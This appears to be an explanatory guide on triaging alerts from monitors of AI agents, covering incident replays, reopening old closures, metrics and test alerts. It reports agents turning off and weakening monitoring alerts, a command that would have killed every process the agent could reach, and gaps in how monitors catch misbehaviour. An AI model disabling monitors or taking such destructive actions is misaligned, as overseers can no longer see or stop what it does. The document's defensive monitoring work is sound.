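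A team can replay the fixed record of a past incident, or put an agent back in the same situation and let it act again. Replaying the record repeats exactly what happened, but it can't show how the agent would react to a new safeguard. Letting the agent act again can show this, though the agent may behave well by chance. In July, OpenAI reran its long-running model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company warned that the model might not repeat its earlier actions.

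One of those misses was a command that would have killed every process the agent was allowed to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it could run. If OpenAI rated the miss as minor because nothing happened, the rating partly reflects luck. Teams learn more from a miss when they rate it by what the activity could have done.

Every replay also has a selection problem, because the archive contains only incidents that somebody eventually found. A team that has never noticed a slow data theft has none to replay, so its recall on the archive may look excellent even if triage misses such thefts.

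### Reopening old closures

A new alert can show that an earlier one was wrongly closed. When triagers close an alert, they should therefore record their explanation and the agent, run, account and service involved. When another alert arrives, a program can find earlier closures that share any of those four details and attach them to the new case. The triager then checks whether each old explanation also accounts for the new activity, and reopens the earlier alert if it does not.

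Suppose monitor A flags two sessions by one agent and monitor B flags neither. Suppose also that both sessions belong to one task, and that either both are part of an incident or both are harmless. Judged alone, each session has a 1.6% chance of being part of an incident. If false alarms on the two sessions were independent, the combined probability would be about 21% (odds of 261 to 999). The true probability is probably lower, because a harmless quirk of the task could trigger A both times, but few triagers would want to close either session without looking at the other.

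Such a rule might have helped at OpenAI, where the alerts of 27 June and 5 July both led responders to the package server. Reopening the June case would have given the people deciding on the restart a reason to read the case file, which may have mentioned the agents' message board.

Shared services make the rule harder to apply. If every agent uses the package server, reopening every closure that mentions it would overwhelm the reviewers. For such services, the rule can be narrower and reopen a closure only if it left something about the service unexplained or if the new activity is of the same kind.

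Reopening cases cannot find an incident that raises only one alert, and it may fail when an agent switches accounts. It also doesn't measure the miss rate. Reopened cases are more suspicious than average, so adding their errors to those from a random sample would make triage look worse than it is.

### Measures to report together

Five figures give a reasonable picture of triage quality: recall, the share of alerts escalated, the time to a decision, the time to an effective stop, and the share of closures with a documented cause. Suppose a team handles 1,000 alerts a month, and later checks establish that 20 were real. The table compares its original practice with three supposed improvements, using invented figures:

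| Practice | Recall | Share escalated | Median time to a decision | Median time to an effective stop | Closures with a documented cause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 80% | 6% | 40 minutes | 70 minutes | 70% |
| Close anything unclear | 50% | 2% | 10 minutes | 45 minutes | 70% |
| Escalate everything | 100% | 100% | 1 minute | 9 hours | – |
| Require a reason, offer a stock phrase | 80% | 6% | 40 minutes | 70 minutes | 100% |

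Closing every unclear alert improves three of the five figures, but the number of missed incidents rises from four to ten. Even the time to a stop improves, because it is calculated only from incidents that somebody stopped, which no longer include the difficult ones. Reporting the share of all known incidents stopped within an hour would reveal the additional misses. Escalating everything gives perfect recall, but whoever receives the 1,000 alerts takes nine hours to reach the ones that matter.

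Because the stock phrase improves only the paperwork, a cause should not count as documented unless a colleague could check it. Analysts at the supercomputing centre could not establish a cause for 24% of alerts even after the fact, so a figure of 100% for documented causes is a reason to look at the entries.

Anyone reporting recall should state which incidents they used to measure it. Recall of 90% on 20 inserted incidents is a different result from 90% on last year's known incidents, and neither is the recall on all incidents that occurred.

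Measured response times depend on the starting point. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a breach in September that OpenAI's monitors flagged within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing three minutes later. The response time is therefore three minutes if measured from the alert, but up to 18 minutes if measured from the breach. Neither figure includes the time taken to decide what to do or to stop the activity.

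*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, which can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop it. Those 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay, since they exclude the time before the instruction. The stop may also be incomplete, because a program that the agent has already started on another machine can keep running without further model output. The stop is effective only if the harmful activity has ended, and someone has to confirm that from the logs.

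### Checking that alerts arrive

All these measures can look healthy even when alerts don't reach the people who should read them. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system, as Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. Ordinary faults, such as a broken connection, can have the same effect, and to a triager the result looks like a shift with no anomalies.

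A regular test alert can show whether the alerting system still works. For example, a program could produce a harmless event every ten minutes that the monitor should flag. A separate receiver checks for the resulting alert and raises an alarm by another route if two in a row fail to arrive, so the team learns of a complete failure within about half an hour. Each test alert should carry a new random code so that an old copy isn't mistaken for a new alert. The receiver needs its own credentials and its own way of paging people, and the monitored agents must not be able to change it. If the receiver runs on the same server as the monitor, one fault can disable both.

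A test alert shows only that its own route works. It could get through even if a setting blocked severe alerts or those from another monitor, so the team needs to test each important combination of severity and monitor. The team can also have the monitor number its real alerts and keep a copy in a log that agents cannot edit. If the receiver gets alerts 411 and 413, someone should look for 412. Numbering does not help when the monitor never raised an alert, so the team still needs to insert incidents.

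The test also has to reach a person sometimes, because a message sent to a channel nobody reads is of no use. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from keeping pages on around the clock for every workload. Only alerts about its most advanced training runs can page a responder at any hour. Most other pages go out in working hours, and pages for internal coding traffic are off. An alert held from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday waits 63 hours. A test that checks only for faults would still pass, because the delivery system would be working as configured. The delay would appear only in the time to a decision.
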